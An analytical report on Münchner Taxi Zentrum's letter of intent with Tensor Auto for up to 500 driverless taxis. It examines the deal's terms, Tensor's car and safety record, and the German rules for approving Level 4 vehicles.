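# Munich taxi operator MTZ's letter of intent with Tensor for up to 500 autonomous taxis

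## What MTZ and Tensor agreed, and what it commits them to

On 27 October 2026 Münchner Taxi Zentrum (MTZ), a Munich taxi company, and Tensor Auto, a Californian developer of self-driving cars, signed a letter of intent to put driverless taxis on German streets. MTZ would run up to 500 of them under its own brand, and Tensor would supply the driving technology. A letter of intent records what two parties plan to do, usually without binding them to buy or deliver anything. The German authorities would also first have to approve the car for driving with nobody at the wheel.

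The terms are in Claims Journal's *German Taxi Operator Deploying up to 500 Autonomous Taxis Under Deal* (2026), a short Reuters report that the insurance trade site reprinted. Reuters gives the day of the signing but not the place. In *Munich Taxi Company Orders 500 Robotaxis*, a post on a blog about self-driving cars, Herger (2026) says the signing took place at the Madrid Autonomous Mobility Summit. The file name of the picture attached to Tensor Auto's *Tensor and Münchner Taxi Zentrum Sign LOI* (2026), "Tensor-MTZ-Madrid", also suggests that it was in Madrid.

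### The two companies

MTZ is a taxi operator with its own cars and drivers. Its fleet had more than 80 hybrid and natural-gas cars plus ten battery-electric ones, according to Taxi Times' *Urbane Mobilität zwischen Gemeinwohl und Börse*, an article from about 2019 on a congress where MTZ's chief executive Gregor Beiner spoke.

The ten electric cars are a small precedent for the Tensor plan, since Beiner was also bringing an unfamiliar kind of car into taxi service. But those cars had drivers, and the Tensor plan is for up to 500 cars. Beiner told the congress that MTZ had worked out with Jaguar what an electric car needs for everyday taxi work, and had then taken ten. The company put four fast chargers into an inner-city car park because it did not want to wait for public ones. Between July 2018 and the congress, the cars covered 700,000 kilometres and carried 60,000 customers. The city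 refunded 20 cents for every kilometre driven with a passenger, up to 40 percent of the purchase price.

Reuters calls MTZ Germany's largest taxi operator but gives no fleet figure. The label makes sense only if it counts the cars that one company runs itself. Most German taxi businesses are small, many with a single car, and they share dispatch centres, which take bookings and pass them to a nearby cab. A dispatch centre's size therefore doesn't show how large any one operator is. Some 90 cars might well be enough to make MTZ the largest operator, and its fleet may have grown since 2019, but the label remains unproven. MTZ's rank matters less for judging the deal than how the number of planned taxis compares with its fleet. Five hundred driverless taxis would be more than five times the fleet that Taxi Times described.

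Beiner also holds office in the taxi trade's associations. Herger calls him president of the Bundesverband Taxi und Mietwagen, the national association of taxi and hire-car firms, and chairman of a European group, Taxis 4 Smart Mobility. The first title appears to be wrong. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the national association's entry of 3 August in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists Herwig Kollar as president. An older article, Taxi Times' *BVTM-Wahlen bestätigen starke Position Berlins*, reports that Beiner joined the board as the member for Bavaria, with Kollar as president. Unless the association changed its president between August and late October, Beiner is at most a board member. The register entry does list the association as a member of the European group. These posts have some bearing on the deal, because someone with standing among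 European taxi firms is a useful first partner for Tensor, which hopes to supply many more of them.

Jay Xiao founded Tensor in 2016, and the company is based in San José. Owners of its car, the Robocar, can drive it themselves or let it drive itself (Leggett, 2026, *Tensor shows its ‘Robocar’ in London*).

### The reported terms

"Up to 500" is a ceiling. MTZ could take five cars, or none, and still be within it.

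Reuters reports that the taxis would operate in German cities, but doesn't name any or say how many cars would stay in Munich. The plan is ambitious for a company whose known fleet is in Munich. Under the Personenbeförderungsgesetz, the federal law on passenger transport, a taxi may wait for customers only in the municipality where its operator has a place of business. To run taxis in Hamburg or Cologne, MTZ would need premises and licences there, or a local partner.

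The companies plan to connect the vehicles to MTZ's existing dispatch platform, so passengers would book them through the same channels they use for an MTZ taxi today. If a driverless car could not make a trip, the dispatcher could send a car with a driver, which a new app with only driverless cars could not do.

Tensor would provide the driving technology by subscription. Reuters does not say who would buy the cars. The subscription might cover only the driving system in cars that MTZ owns, or it might include the cars too. This matters a lot for a mid-sized taxi firm, because whoever owns the cars would be left with them if approval came late or passengers stayed away.

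MTZ would keep control of fleet operations, customer relationships and operational data. Together with the subscription, this makes the plan an example of the operator-run model, in which the taxi company runs the fleet, keeps its customers and pays the technology company for the driving system. In the alternative, a platform-run model, the technology company or a ride-hailing app controls the service and the customer relationship. A taxi firm may then still get work cleaning and charging the cars, but it no longer has its own customers. The title of Tensor's release describes the letter as putting taxi operators "at the Center of Autonomous Mobility in Germany", which is a sales pitch to firms that fear this outcome.

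The clause on data will need more work than the others. Bookings, fares and customer details clearly belong to MTZ. But a developer of driving software normally also wants road recordings from the same cars, especially of moments when the software performed poorly. A final contract would have to specify who gets which data.

The companies will also "explore" offering the vehicles to private buyers in Germany, which is the loosest of their commitments. This fits Tensor's marketing of the car. Leggett reported in March 2026 that the company was promoting it in London as a Level 4 vehicle for personal ownership. It remains open whether MTZ would sell the cars, service them or only display them.

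Tensor and MTZ also have a target of putting 10,000 additional vehicles on Europe's roads, through taxi and fleet operators, within 24 months of the car becoming available in the region. The 24 months have no set start date, because "available" could mean the first approval, the first sale or the first delivery. Other companies would have to take the cars, so the target is not MTZ's to fulfil and is best read as Tensor's hope for the market.

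The companies did not disclose financial terms such as the price of the car, the subscription fee or any deposit. The Reuters report also does not include a delivery date, a minimum number of cars, a penalty for late delivery or withdrawal, or any exclusivity terms, so MTZ may be free to sign with one of Tensor's competitors, and Tensor with another Munich taxi firm. Nor does the report specify who would insure the cars, who would pay for the staff monitoring them, or how long the letter runs.

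### Level 4 and its conditions

According to Reuters, the agreement is contingent on Germany granting Level 4 approvals. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must be able to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the car drives itself under set conditions without a person ready to take over, and it must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car would do the same under any conditions. Level 4 is the important step for a taxi company because a taxi at Level 2 or 3 still needs a paid driver.

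The "set conditions" in the definition of Level 4 are the roads, weather, speeds and other limits within which the developer designed the system to drive. Engineers call them the operational design domain, or ODD. News reports tend to leave them out. The Star's *Uber and Autobrains plan to test self-driving taxis in Munich* (2026), for instance, explains that a Level 4 taxi operates without a driver and that no human intervention is required. That is broadly right within the ODD, although German law still requires a technical supervisor to watch from outside the car. Beyond the ODD, the car has to stop, stay in the depot or have a person drive it.

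A system that can drive only on dry city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour would still count as Level 4. It could not take passengers to Munich's airport, which is some 30 kilometres from the city centre and mostly along a motorway, and it could not operate on a snowy January morning, when plenty of people want a taxi. Another Level 4 system might manage both, so two fleets of 500 could earn very different sums.

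Tensor addresses the limits on when and where its car can drive itself with a steering wheel that folds away. Herger points out that a person can use the wheel to drive in regions outside the car's operating conditions. This is much more useful to a private owner, who is already in the car, than to a taxi operator whose car carries only a passenger. MTZ would have to send a driver out to the car, or keep one in it for the whole shift and pay the wages that the driverless car was supposed to save. The reported terms don't specify the operating conditions that Tensor's car must meet before MTZ takes any.

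### Letter of intent or order?

Herger writes in the headline that MTZ ordered 500 robotaxis, and in the post that Beiner signed "an order for 500 Tensor robotaxis". Reuters reports a letter of intent. Both accounts describe the same signing on the same day, so they cannot both be right.

The evidence favours Reuters. Tensor would have good reason to announce an order if it had one, but the title of its English release says "LOI". The German version, Tensor Auto's *Tensor und das Münchner Taxi Zentrum unterzeichnen eine Absichtserklärung* (2026), also calls the agreement a declaration of intent. Herger's post also left out the "up to" before 500, and its description of Beiner's position at the national association does not match the register.

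What each side owes depends on whether the agreement is a reservation, a firm order or a supply contract. A customer who makes a reservation gets a place in the queue, often for a refundable deposit, and can usually walk away. A firm order is a promise to buy a stated number of cars at a stated price, and it becomes a contract of sale once the seller accepts it. Under section 433 of the German Civil Code, the seller must then hand over the cars and the buyer must pay for and take them. A supply contract also governs deliveries over months or years, with schedules, quality standards, spare parts, repairs and usually penalties for delay. For driverless taxis, it would also have to cover software updates, since a car without them could soon be unfit for service.

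Tensor has at least one firm order from a taxi company, though even a firm order need not lead to a driverless service. Taxi 40100 (2026), a dispatch company in Vienna, announced on 7 December that it had ordered a single car, one of the first production models, and expected delivery within weeks. Austria has no legal framework yet for driverless taxis, so the company will use the car for tests with a driver on board.

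The best guide to the wording of a Tensor letter of intent is one that the Danish car-sharing company GreenMobility (2025) announced in November 2025, for up to 2,000 cars in Denmark. GreenMobility, which is listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange, told investors that the letter was non-binding and exploratory, that the terms were still to be negotiated, and that "there can be no assurance that any final agreements will be executed". In the same notice, its chief executive, Kasper Gjedsted, spoke of "securing early access" to the car. The number was ambitious, since GreenMobility then ran 1,400 vehicles in all. MTZ's letter may be firmer, but it is also a letter of intent with Tensor for "up to" a number of cars larger than the signer's known fleet, and it would be surprising if its terms were very different.

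A letter of intent can still contain binding terms. German law has no special rules for such letters, and a court would ask what the parties meant, whatever the document is called. Under Section 154 of the Civil Code, there is, in case of doubt, no contract until the parties have agreed on every point that either of them wanted to settle. If MTZ and Tensor have yet to agree on a price, neither could sue the other for 500 cars or for payment.

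Companies often include side agreements in a letter of intent. They may promise confidentiality, rule out talks with competitors for a few months, divide the costs of preparation, or choose the law and the court for any dispute. These clauses are binding if the companies word them as obligations, and a company that breaks one may owe damages. The parties can also agree on a fee for whoever pulls out. A preliminary contract (*Vorvertrag*) is a stronger commitment because both sides promise to conclude the main contract later, but it is binding only if they have already settled the essential terms.

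German law also gives negotiating parties some protection if they rely on each other's assurances. Either side may normally break off talks without paying anything. But if one side let the other believe that the contract was certain and then withdrew without good reason, it may have to reimburse what the other spent in reliance on it. For MTZ, that might be the cost of a charging depot, but probably not the lost profits from the taxis. This assumes that German law governs the letter, which it may not, since Tensor is a Californian company.

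The condition about Level 4 approval can make the deal sound firmer than it is. If Beiner had signed a binding order for 500 cars conditional on German approval, the order would take effect on approval under section 158 of the Civil Code, and MTZ would have to buy the cars. Under an ordinary letter of intent, approval creates no such duty. It removes one reason not to sign a contract, but MTZ and Tensor would still have to agree on the price, the dates and the number of cars.

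## Whether Tensor can deliver the car

When MTZ and Tensor signed their letter in October 2026, Tensor had not built a production car. The factory in Vietnam started a month later, and no customer is likely to have a car before the new year. So MTZ has to judge a company that has never delivered a car, mostly from evidence the company itself provides.

### From AutoX to Tensor

Jay (Jianxiong) Xiao, a former Princeton professor of computer vision and robotics, founded Tensor in San José in 2016 under the name AutoX. *Tensor wants to be the first company to sell you a ‘robocar’* (Hawkins, 2025), an article on the news site The Verge, gives the company's own account of what followed. In 2018 AutoX started a delivery service in San José with self-driving cars, which handled more than 1,000 orders before the pandemic stopped it. In 2019 the company expanded to China, where it later ran a fleet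 of driverless taxis. It then wound down the Chinese business, and in 2025 it renamed itself Tensor and turned to selling cars to private owners.

Accounts differ on whether AutoX was an American or a Chinese company. TTNews' *Lyft Plans Fleet of Hundreds of Tensor Robocars From 2027* (2025) describes Tensor as "born out of Chinese company AutoX", while Tensor insists that it has been American since its founding. AutoX was testing cars around San José before it had a business in China, which supports Tensor's account, but its only driverless taxi service was in China. Hawkins thought it likely that AutoX had split off its American team to get around US restrictions on Chinese software in vehicles, and a spokesperson did not answer questions about the link. Those restrictions don't apply in Germany, but they matter to MTZ because Tensor would have fewer customers to pay for the software if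 it could not sell in the United States.

Tensor's statement says both that the company divested its Chinese business and that all the offices there have closed, so it is unclear whether another company took over any of the business. If one did, a buyer of Tensor's cars would want to know which company it was, and which engineers, road recordings and code stayed with Tensor.

Little is public about Tensor's owners. The company told The Verge that its US employees control it and that a "significant majority" of the investment comes from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States, but it didn't name any shareholders or give a sum. The rest of the investment could come from elsewhere, and the Chinese internet group Alibaba backed AutoX in its early years. Tensor is private, so it doesn't have to publish accounts as a listed company like GreenMobility does.

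Tensor's finances matter more to MTZ than a carmaker's finances matter to most buyers. If the maker of an ordinary car goes bankrupt, the owner can keep driving it, and an independent garage can repair most faults. If Tensor went bankrupt, its taxis would stop getting software updates and would probably soon have to stop driving themselves. Before paying a deposit, MTZ should want to see Tensor's accounts and a plan for who would maintain the software if Tensor no longer could.

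### The car

The Robocar carries cameras, lidar and radar because each works where another is weak. A camera can read a traffic light, a road sign or the brake lights of the car ahead. But low sun or darkness can blind it, and it has to estimate distance from the picture.

Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing the echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Many such measurements give a three-dimensional outline of the street by day or night, though fog and spray scatter the light.

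Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and rain. The change in the echo's frequency also gives the speed of whatever the waves hit. However, radar produces a coarse picture, which can make it hard to distinguish a stopped car from a metal sign beside the road. If a cyclist without lights comes out of a side street on a wet night, the cameras may detect very little, but the lidar should detect the shape and the radar the movement.

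Published counts of these sensors differ. A February release by Tensor and the chip designer Arm (2026) lists 37 cameras, five lidars and 11 radars. *Nhà máy VinFast Hải Phòng chính thức sản xuất xe tự lái* (Yên Chi, 2026), a report on Tensor's December announcement, lists 17 exterior cameras, five lidars and six radars. Both camera counts can be right, because the lower one covers only the outside of the car. The December radar count may leave out some smaller units, or Tensor may have dropped five radars on the way to production. The February release is the better source for the design, because it is the fuller specification and Tensor put its name to it. A contract should still state which sensors are on the cars that leave the factory.

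Keeping the sensors clean is a more ordinary problem. Timothy B. Lee sat in a prototype in 2026 and then wrote *Why it might not make sense for you to own a self-driving* for the newsletter Understanding AI. His article describes a large water tank under the bonnet for washing the cameras and other sensors. Tensor designed the tank to last a private owner for months. A taxi drives several times as far, so MTZ would have to refill it much more often.

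Eight Nvidia processors do most of the computing. They use the sensor data to work out what is around the car, predict how it will move and choose a path. Automotive Dive describes two AI systems that share this work. One learned from recordings of expert drivers and reacts quickly. The other was trained on images and text and is meant to reason about rare situations, which might include a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Because the computers are in the car, it should not need a mobile connection to steer or brake, although people monitoring it remotely would need one.

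Together the processors can perform 8,000 trillion operations a second, about 55 times the capacity of the chips that Tesla put into its cars from 2019 to 2023. But capacity is a poor guide to how well the car drives. As Lee recalls, Tesla claimed for years that its cars already had the hardware to drive themselves, and Elon Musk now concedes that the ones from that period probably don't. Tensor has given its car more computing power than Tesla did, but it has yet to show that its software is good enough to use it.

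In an ordinary car, the driver can take over when something breaks, but the Robocar needs its own backup systems. Its steering and brakes work by wire, meaning that electrical signals carry the commands and no mechanical link is needed. According to *Tensor Level-4 personal robocar* (2026), a video report from January, Tensor's design duplicates the braking, steering, power supply and computing systems, and its partners include Bosch, ZF and Autoliv. If one brake controller loses power, a second with its own supply has to take over in a fraction of a second so that the car can stay in its lane and stop somewhere safe. Engineers call such a design fail-operational. A system that simply switched off would be dangerous in moving traffic.

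Duplicate parts protect against broken hardware. They do nothing if the main computer and its backup misjudge the same cyclist in the same way.

Steering by wire also makes the wheel easier to fold away, because no steering column has to connect it to the front axle. The pedals retract as well. The wheel lets a person drive in conditions the car isn't designed to handle itself. MTZ staff could also use it to move cars around a depot or fetch one that had stopped in a snowstorm, without a tow truck. MTZ could start with drivers while it waited for approval to run without them, though the cars would be very expensive for taxis that still needed drivers.

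Taxi companies appear to get the same car as private owners. Yên Chi reports that Tensor said in December it had designed the Robocar for both from the outset. This is a change of emphasis from the February release with Arm, which called the car "built for private ownership at scale". TTNews reports that all Robocars will leave the factory with the platform of the American ride-hailing company Lyft installed, so that private owners can also earn money with them where Level 4 driving is available.

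Some of the luxury equipment could be useful in a taxi. Flaherty's *First personal robocar* describes four displays for communicating with pedestrians and other vehicles, which an operator might use to show a waiting passenger which car to get into. But at about 5.5 metres, the Robocar is longer than a long-wheelbase Mercedes S-Class, and Munich's taxi ranks are already short of space.

### The factory and the dates

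VinFast, Vietnam's largest carmaker, builds the Robocar at its plant in Haiphong. It presses, welds and paints the body, assembles the car and calibrates the sensors, while Tensor handles the design and software. VinFast has the least practice in calibration, where small errors matter. If a lidar pointed one degree to the side and this went uncorrected, it would place a pedestrian 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres from their true position.

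Factory space should not delay MTZ's cars. VinFast built its 200,000th car of 2025 in Haiphong that December, and on its best day the plant built 1,062 cars, more than twice the maximum of 500 in MTZ's letter. The plant was running at full capacity that month with VinFast's own models, but the number of Robocars it can build will depend more on the supply of lidars and processors, and on how long each car takes to calibrate.

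Tensor has missed its first delivery date, though not by much. In August 2025 it promised deliveries in the second half of 2026, and it repeated that date in its release for the car's Dubai debut. In October 2025, Engadget's *Tensor's Robocar will be 'Lyft-ready' out of the factory* reported a plan to deliver the first cars by the end of 2026, alongside a computer rendering. In the February release, Tensor promised the car to buyers in the United States, the EU and the Middle East within the year. When Lee saw the prototype in San Francisco, Tensor still hoped to launch in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, but American buyers would have to wait until 2027. Lee could not ride in the car because it was not yet street-legal.

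On 7 December 2026 Tensor announced that production had started on 28 November. Deliveries are now due to start in early 2027, first in the Emirates, then in the United States and the EU. The first customers face a delay of a few months, which is modest for a new company's first car. European customers are worse off, because they were promised cars in 2026 and now come after two other markets, with no date of their own. The only known exception is the Viennese dispatch company's test car, which is due within weeks.

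In the car industry, "start of production" is when a factory begins building cars for customers on its final equipment, after prototypes and trial runs. Reaching it means that Tensor and VinFast have settled on a design, suppliers are delivering parts and the line can build a complete car.

The start of production does not show how many cars will follow, or how fast. Yên Chi writes of mass production, but *Tensor Robocar alcanza la fase de inicio de producción (SOP)* (Europa Press, 2026), which summarizes Tensor's own release, mentions only the first car off the assembly line. New models usually start slowly while the factory finds and fixes faults. The milestone also covers only the hardware. A factory can build a Level 4 car before the software is fit to drive without supervision, and before any authority has allowed it to.

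### Reservations, letters and one small order

Tensor says it has more than 8,000 reservations and letters of intent for the Robocar, but it doesn't say how many of each. The total is best read as a measure of interest because a letter for "up to" a number of cars may involve no money, unlike a private buyer's reservation with a paid deposit. If Tensor counts GreenMobility's letter for up to 2,000 cars and MTZ's for up to 500 at their maximums, the two make up almost a third of the total.

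Lyft is Tensor's best-known fleet customer. In October 2025 it announced a plan to run hundreds of Robocars in Europe and North America from 2027. Engadget and TTNews both write that Lyft has committed to buying cars. This would be a first for Lyft, which until then had only offered other firms' driverless cars through its app or managed their fleets. But the terms TTNews reports are weaker than a commitment to buy, since Lyft has "reserved" the cars through affiliates, subject to regulatory approval. Lyft and Tensor did not disclose the financial terms or the first cities.

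The deal also looks small beside that of Lyft's rival Uber, which has committed with its partners to at least 20,000 driverless cars from the carmaker Lucid and the developer Nuro. A large customer like Lyft would help MTZ by helping to keep Tensor in business, but if Tensor has few cars to send to Europe in 2027, Lyft may well get them before MTZ does.

In August 2026 the Danish company GreenMobility made a deal with another supplier, the Chinese developer WeRide, whose driverless cars already carry Uber's customers in Abu Dhabi. GreenMobility's letter with Tensor was non-binding, so the company was free to do this unless the two had also agreed on exclusivity. It is unclear whether GreenMobility still wants Tensor's cars. Even if the letter still stands, GreenMobility now has less reason to wait for Tensor if its cars are late.

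Tensor also has an arrangement with Marti, a Turkish ride-hailing company. As with the others, its value depends on how many cars Marti must take and whether Marti has paid anything. The Viennese order for one car is firmer than any of these plans.

### What is known about its safety

No known public record shows how far the Robocar has driven itself, with or without a safety driver, or how often it has crashed. This is the largest gap in the case for the car. The available records cover AutoX's and Tensor's test cars in California, where companies have to report some of their testing to the state.

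Some of the older figures look good. California counts a "disengagement" when the technology fails or the safety driver takes over for safety reasons. In 2018 AutoX's cars drove 22,710 miles and averaged 190.8 miles per disengagement, according to The Robot Report, while the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, averaged 11,017. In 2020 AutoX averaged 20,367 miles, about a hundred times as many as in 2018, and ranked third in the state behind Waymo and Cruise, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). AutoX reported no disengagements for 2023.

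These numbers are weak evidence. Each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, and one that tests on quiet roads will have fewer. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) could not explain why AutoX reported none, and pointed out that Cruise, which also reported none, was having well-known troubles. A rate such as one in 20,367 miles may also be based on only a few disengagements if the company drove little. The figures also come from different cars, very likely running different software, since Tensor now describes its system as learning entirely from data.

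The state's more recent figures leave out much of what a buyer would want to know. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the total distance that all companies drove on public roads in the year to November 2025, but no figure for Tensor. The reports behind that total exclude simulation, private roads and everything outside California, so Tensor may have done a lot of testing that does not appear in them. MarkLines' *VinFast highlights Tensor partnership while advancing L4 autonomous roadmap* (2026) reports that prototypes had been on test in several regions by March 2026, but it does not give the distances or results a buyer would need to judge that testing.

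Permits are a slightly better guide, because an authority has to grant them. In July 2020, AutoX received permission to test in California without a safety driver. In *AutoX granted Driverless Permit by California DMV*, Butcher (2020) counts it as the third company to receive this permission, while Tensor says it was the second. In early 2024, it was still one of only six companies with that permission. In October 2026, the California DMV (2026) also listed Tensor among the 26 companies that may test with a safety driver.

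Carrying the public requires a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). An older CPUC list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, lists AutoX only for a pilot with a safety driver. TTNews reported that, as of October 2025, Tensor still had no permit to carry the public without a safety driver, and only Waymo had one.

Tensor has barely used the pilot. Platform Aeronaut's *Tensor Auto*, a page that tracks Tensor's filings with the commission, lists three cars and no passenger miles in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, one car with a safety driver carried 23 passengers and covered 105 miles, a distance a Munich taxi can drive in a day. The car was probably not a Robocar, given what Lee learned about the prototype.

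The California DMV (2026) had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026. Its list from mid-2019 onwards includes two from Tensor, both from 2025. California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2025), the second of these, describes a truck reversing into a Tensor test car, a 2020 Chrysler Pacifica minivan, and causing a scratch. The minivan was stopped in traffic in San José, with a person driving it manually.

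Two reports would be reassuring if Tensor's cars had driven many miles. Waymo accounts for most of the list, but it had also driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

As a statistical rule of thumb, if a fleet covers *n* kilometres without a serious crash, one can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of serious crashes is below 3/*n* per kilometre. To show with that confidence that the Robocar has fewer than one serious crash per million kilometres, Tensor would need three million kilometres without any. Fifty taxis each driving 60,000 kilometres a year would cover that distance in a year, but the result would be valid only if the software and the kind of driving stayed much the same. The 105 miles driven in California is about 170 kilometres, all with a person at the wheel.

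Tensor has a certificate under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. The standard sets out how a company should look for weaknesses in a car's electronics and software, rate the risks, test its defences and respond to new attacks, from the first design until the last car is scrapped. Such certificates normally cover the company's procedures. They don't guarantee that the car is secure against hacking, and they don't cover driving safety, such as whether the car brakes for a child. The certificate still matters to MTZ because the cars receive software over the air, and a single successful attack could stop the whole fleet.

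In August 2025 Tensor also claimed that the car met American, European and Gulf safety standards (Awan, 2025). Such standards largely cover features such as crash protection, brakes and lights, and a manufacturer's claim to meet them does not replace approval by an authority.

MTZ could learn more from an insurer's quote. If an insurer had reviewed Tensor's test data and quoted a premium for a taxi with nobody at the wheel, MTZ would have an outside opinion from a company that stood to lose money by being wrong. Tensor is working with Marsh on a policy for Robocar owners, according to Automotive Dive, but Marsh is a broker, and brokers arrange cover and do not usually carry the risk themselves.

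## Getting a driverless taxi approved in Germany

Germany and France were the first countries in Europe to pass laws for Level 4 cars, according to *Autonomes Fahren*, a paper of 28 May 2026 by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The German law dates from 2021, so MTZ and Tensor don't have to wait for a new one. Kizilirmak (2026) writes in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that the country already allows driverless taxis in principle.

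The research service found that, in practice, carmakers had not introduced Level 4 systems on any significant scale. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a February position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, reports that the step from testing to regular service has stalled in Germany while other countries are moving faster.

The rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) and in the ordinance that supplies the details (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, 2022). The latest changes to both come from an act that the Bundestag passed on 26 March 2026. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, consented on 8 May (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher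 Vorschriften*, 2026).

Before a taxi can drive with nobody at the wheel, the federal vehicle authority (KBA) has to approve the vehicle. An authority designated under state law then has to approve the roads it will use, and the registration office has to register it. Before these steps, Tensor would normally need a testing permit to collect evidence in German traffic. The licence to run a taxi business is separate.

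### The testing permit

The vehicle's keeper applies to the KBA for a testing permit. Under German law, the keeper (*Halter*) is whoever uses the car on their own account and decides what happens to it, and doesn't have to be the owner. Tensor would probably be the keeper during development. In taxi service it would probably be MTZ, even if Tensor or a leasing company owned the cars.

The car first needs ordinary vehicle approval. The applicant then submits a development plan that describes the changes to the car, the functions being tested and how staff will monitor them. Someone must be able to switch the system off at any time and override it on the spot. The ordinance assumes that self-driving functions were added to a car that was already approved. That fits a converted minivan better than the Robocar, whose sensors and computers are installed at the factory. Tensor might have to present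 the installation of its software as the change.

The permit usually runs for up to four years, and the KBA extends it by two years at a time if the conditions are still met. The 2026 act also lets the KBA exempt test cars from the general German rules on how vehicles must be built and equipped.

The ordinance sets no deadline for the KBA's decision, here or at the next step. Under general administrative law, an applicant can usually sue an authority that hasn't decided after three months, unless the authority has a good reason for taking longer, such as incomplete test results.

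A testing permit from another country is unlikely to save much time. The German car supplier AUMOVIO is lobbying for European countries to recognise each other's testing permits, according to Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages' *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens beim Automatisierten und Autonomen Fahren* (2025). This suggests that they don't already do so. Tests in Vienna could still give Tensor useful data for a German application.

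A testing permit allows little, as the case of the Chinese developer Momenta, Uber's partner in Munich, shows. In early August 2026, Momenta announced that the KBA had approved its technology for use throughout Germany, but initially only for test drives, according to Holzer's *Waymo Begins Robotaxi Test Rides in Munich*. In November, Momenta and Uber were offering the public rides in Munich. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Autonomes Fahren in München* (2026) describes these rides as free and with a safety driver on board.

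That person is there because section 1i of the Act requires a technical supervisor to be on site, monitoring an autonomous function the whole time. The section also allows test cars to run only for testing. Momenta may test throughout Germany, but to carry passengers with nobody in the front, it would still need approval for the vehicle, approval for each operating area and a new registration. MTZ would still have all of those steps ahead of it if Tensor announced a German testing permit.

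### The permit for the vehicle

The manufacturer applies to the KBA for the operating permit (*Betriebserlaubnis*). For the Robocar, the manufacturer would be Tensor, unless VinFast took on that legal role. The application includes an operating manual, a description of what the car can do, a safety concept, an IT security concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The manufacturer also has to show that the car can cope with conditions that may occur on its roads but can't be reproduced in a test.

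The KBA examines the documents, involves the federal IT security agency, and checks a car that the manufacturer must provide free of charge. It can pass much of this work to an outside testing organisation. The KBA chooses scenarios from the manufacturer's catalogue, and some of the driving tests must take place in real traffic. The testers may cause faults on purpose or take the car into surroundings it wasn't designed for, to see whether it recognises its limits.

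The test cases must be able to show that the car is safer than cars driven by people. To meet this standard, Tensor would have to give the KBA the kind of test results that Tensor has not published.

The car must recognise emergency vehicles, roadworks, worn-out lane markings and police officers' hand signals. When it gives way, it must normally stay more than three seconds from a possible collision with whoever has priority. A car approaching at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a Robocar turning into a main road would need a larger gap than that, and might wait quite a while for one on a busy Munich street. The manufacturer may set a shorter time if a documented safety analysis justifies it.

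An operating permit covers the car as the KBA examined it. The KBA must approve any later change before anyone uses it, and must revoke the permit if an unauthorised change means the car no longer meets the conditions. Tensor updates its cars' software over the air, but a correction that improved driving in San José would need the KBA's permission before 500 taxis in Munich could use it. MTZ may care as much about fast approval of updates as about getting the first permit quickly.

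Tensor could also get an operating permit in another country first. The KBA can treat a permit from another EU or European Economic Area state as equal to its own if the foreign authority tested to an equivalent standard. The vehicle's keeper, here MTZ, would have to apply for this recognition.

The order of these steps gives MTZ some protection, because the ordinance bars manufacturers from selling an autonomous vehicle without a valid operating permit. However, if a car can also be driven by a person, section 1h of the Act lets an authority approve it without considering its self-driving function, provided that the function is switched off and cannot affect the approved systems. Switching it on later requires a special permit from the KBA. Tensor might be able to deliver the Robocar to MTZ this way, for use with drivers at first.

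### The operating area

The keeper, which would be MTZ, draws up the operating area and applies for its approval. MTZ would have to submit a digital map of the roads, describe the service and show that a technical supervisor could switch off the car or approve a manoeuvre at any time, anywhere in the area. It would therefore need reliable mobile reception on every road in the area, including the tunnels on Munich's ring road. It would also have to name its technical supervisors and supply their certificates of good conduct and driving records.

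State law determines which authority decides on approval. In Bavaria, section 19a of the state's ordinance on transport responsibilities, Gesetze Bayern's *ZustVVerk*, sets this out. The authority must consult the municipality concerned, unless the municipality is itself the authority, but does not need its consent. On federal motorways, the federal government's motorway company, Autobahn GmbH, decides. To offer trips to Munich airport by motorway, MTZ would need approval from both the state-designated authority and Autobahn GmbH.

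The authority compares the map with the vehicle's permit. For instance, if the KBA has approved the car for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, the area cannot include a motorway. The authority also checks that the roads meet the car's technical requirements and that the service would not hold up traffic or add significantly to the usual local risk. It can ask MTZ to pay for an expert report and can forbid passengers for an initial period.

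Part of that check may come to resemble a driving test. At a demonstration in Berlin on 9 June, the association of the TÜV testing companies simulated such a test with EDGAR, a research car from the Technical University of Munich (AUTO BILD, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026).

One approval can cover many identical cars, so MTZ would not have to submit a separate map for each taxi. But it would need a new approval for every city, and another authority might interpret the same rules differently. In 2024 the federal transport ministry published a guide to make decisions more uniform, but its criteria are only recommendations. Volkswagen's software company CARIAD is still lobbying for rules that apply across state borders and for area approvals that are proportionate and affordable, according to Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages' *Unterstützung autonome Fahrzeuge in Deutschland zuzulassen ("Gesetz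 zum autonomen Fahren")* (2025). CARIAD has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint is consistent with Bitkom's account of where projects get stuck. The need for approval in each city is another reason for MTZ to begin with Munich alone.

The ordinance sets no deadline for this decision either. After granting approval, the authority could suspend it if long roadworks changed a junction so that it no longer met the car's requirements. The suspension would last until MTZ showed that the cars could still drive there safely.

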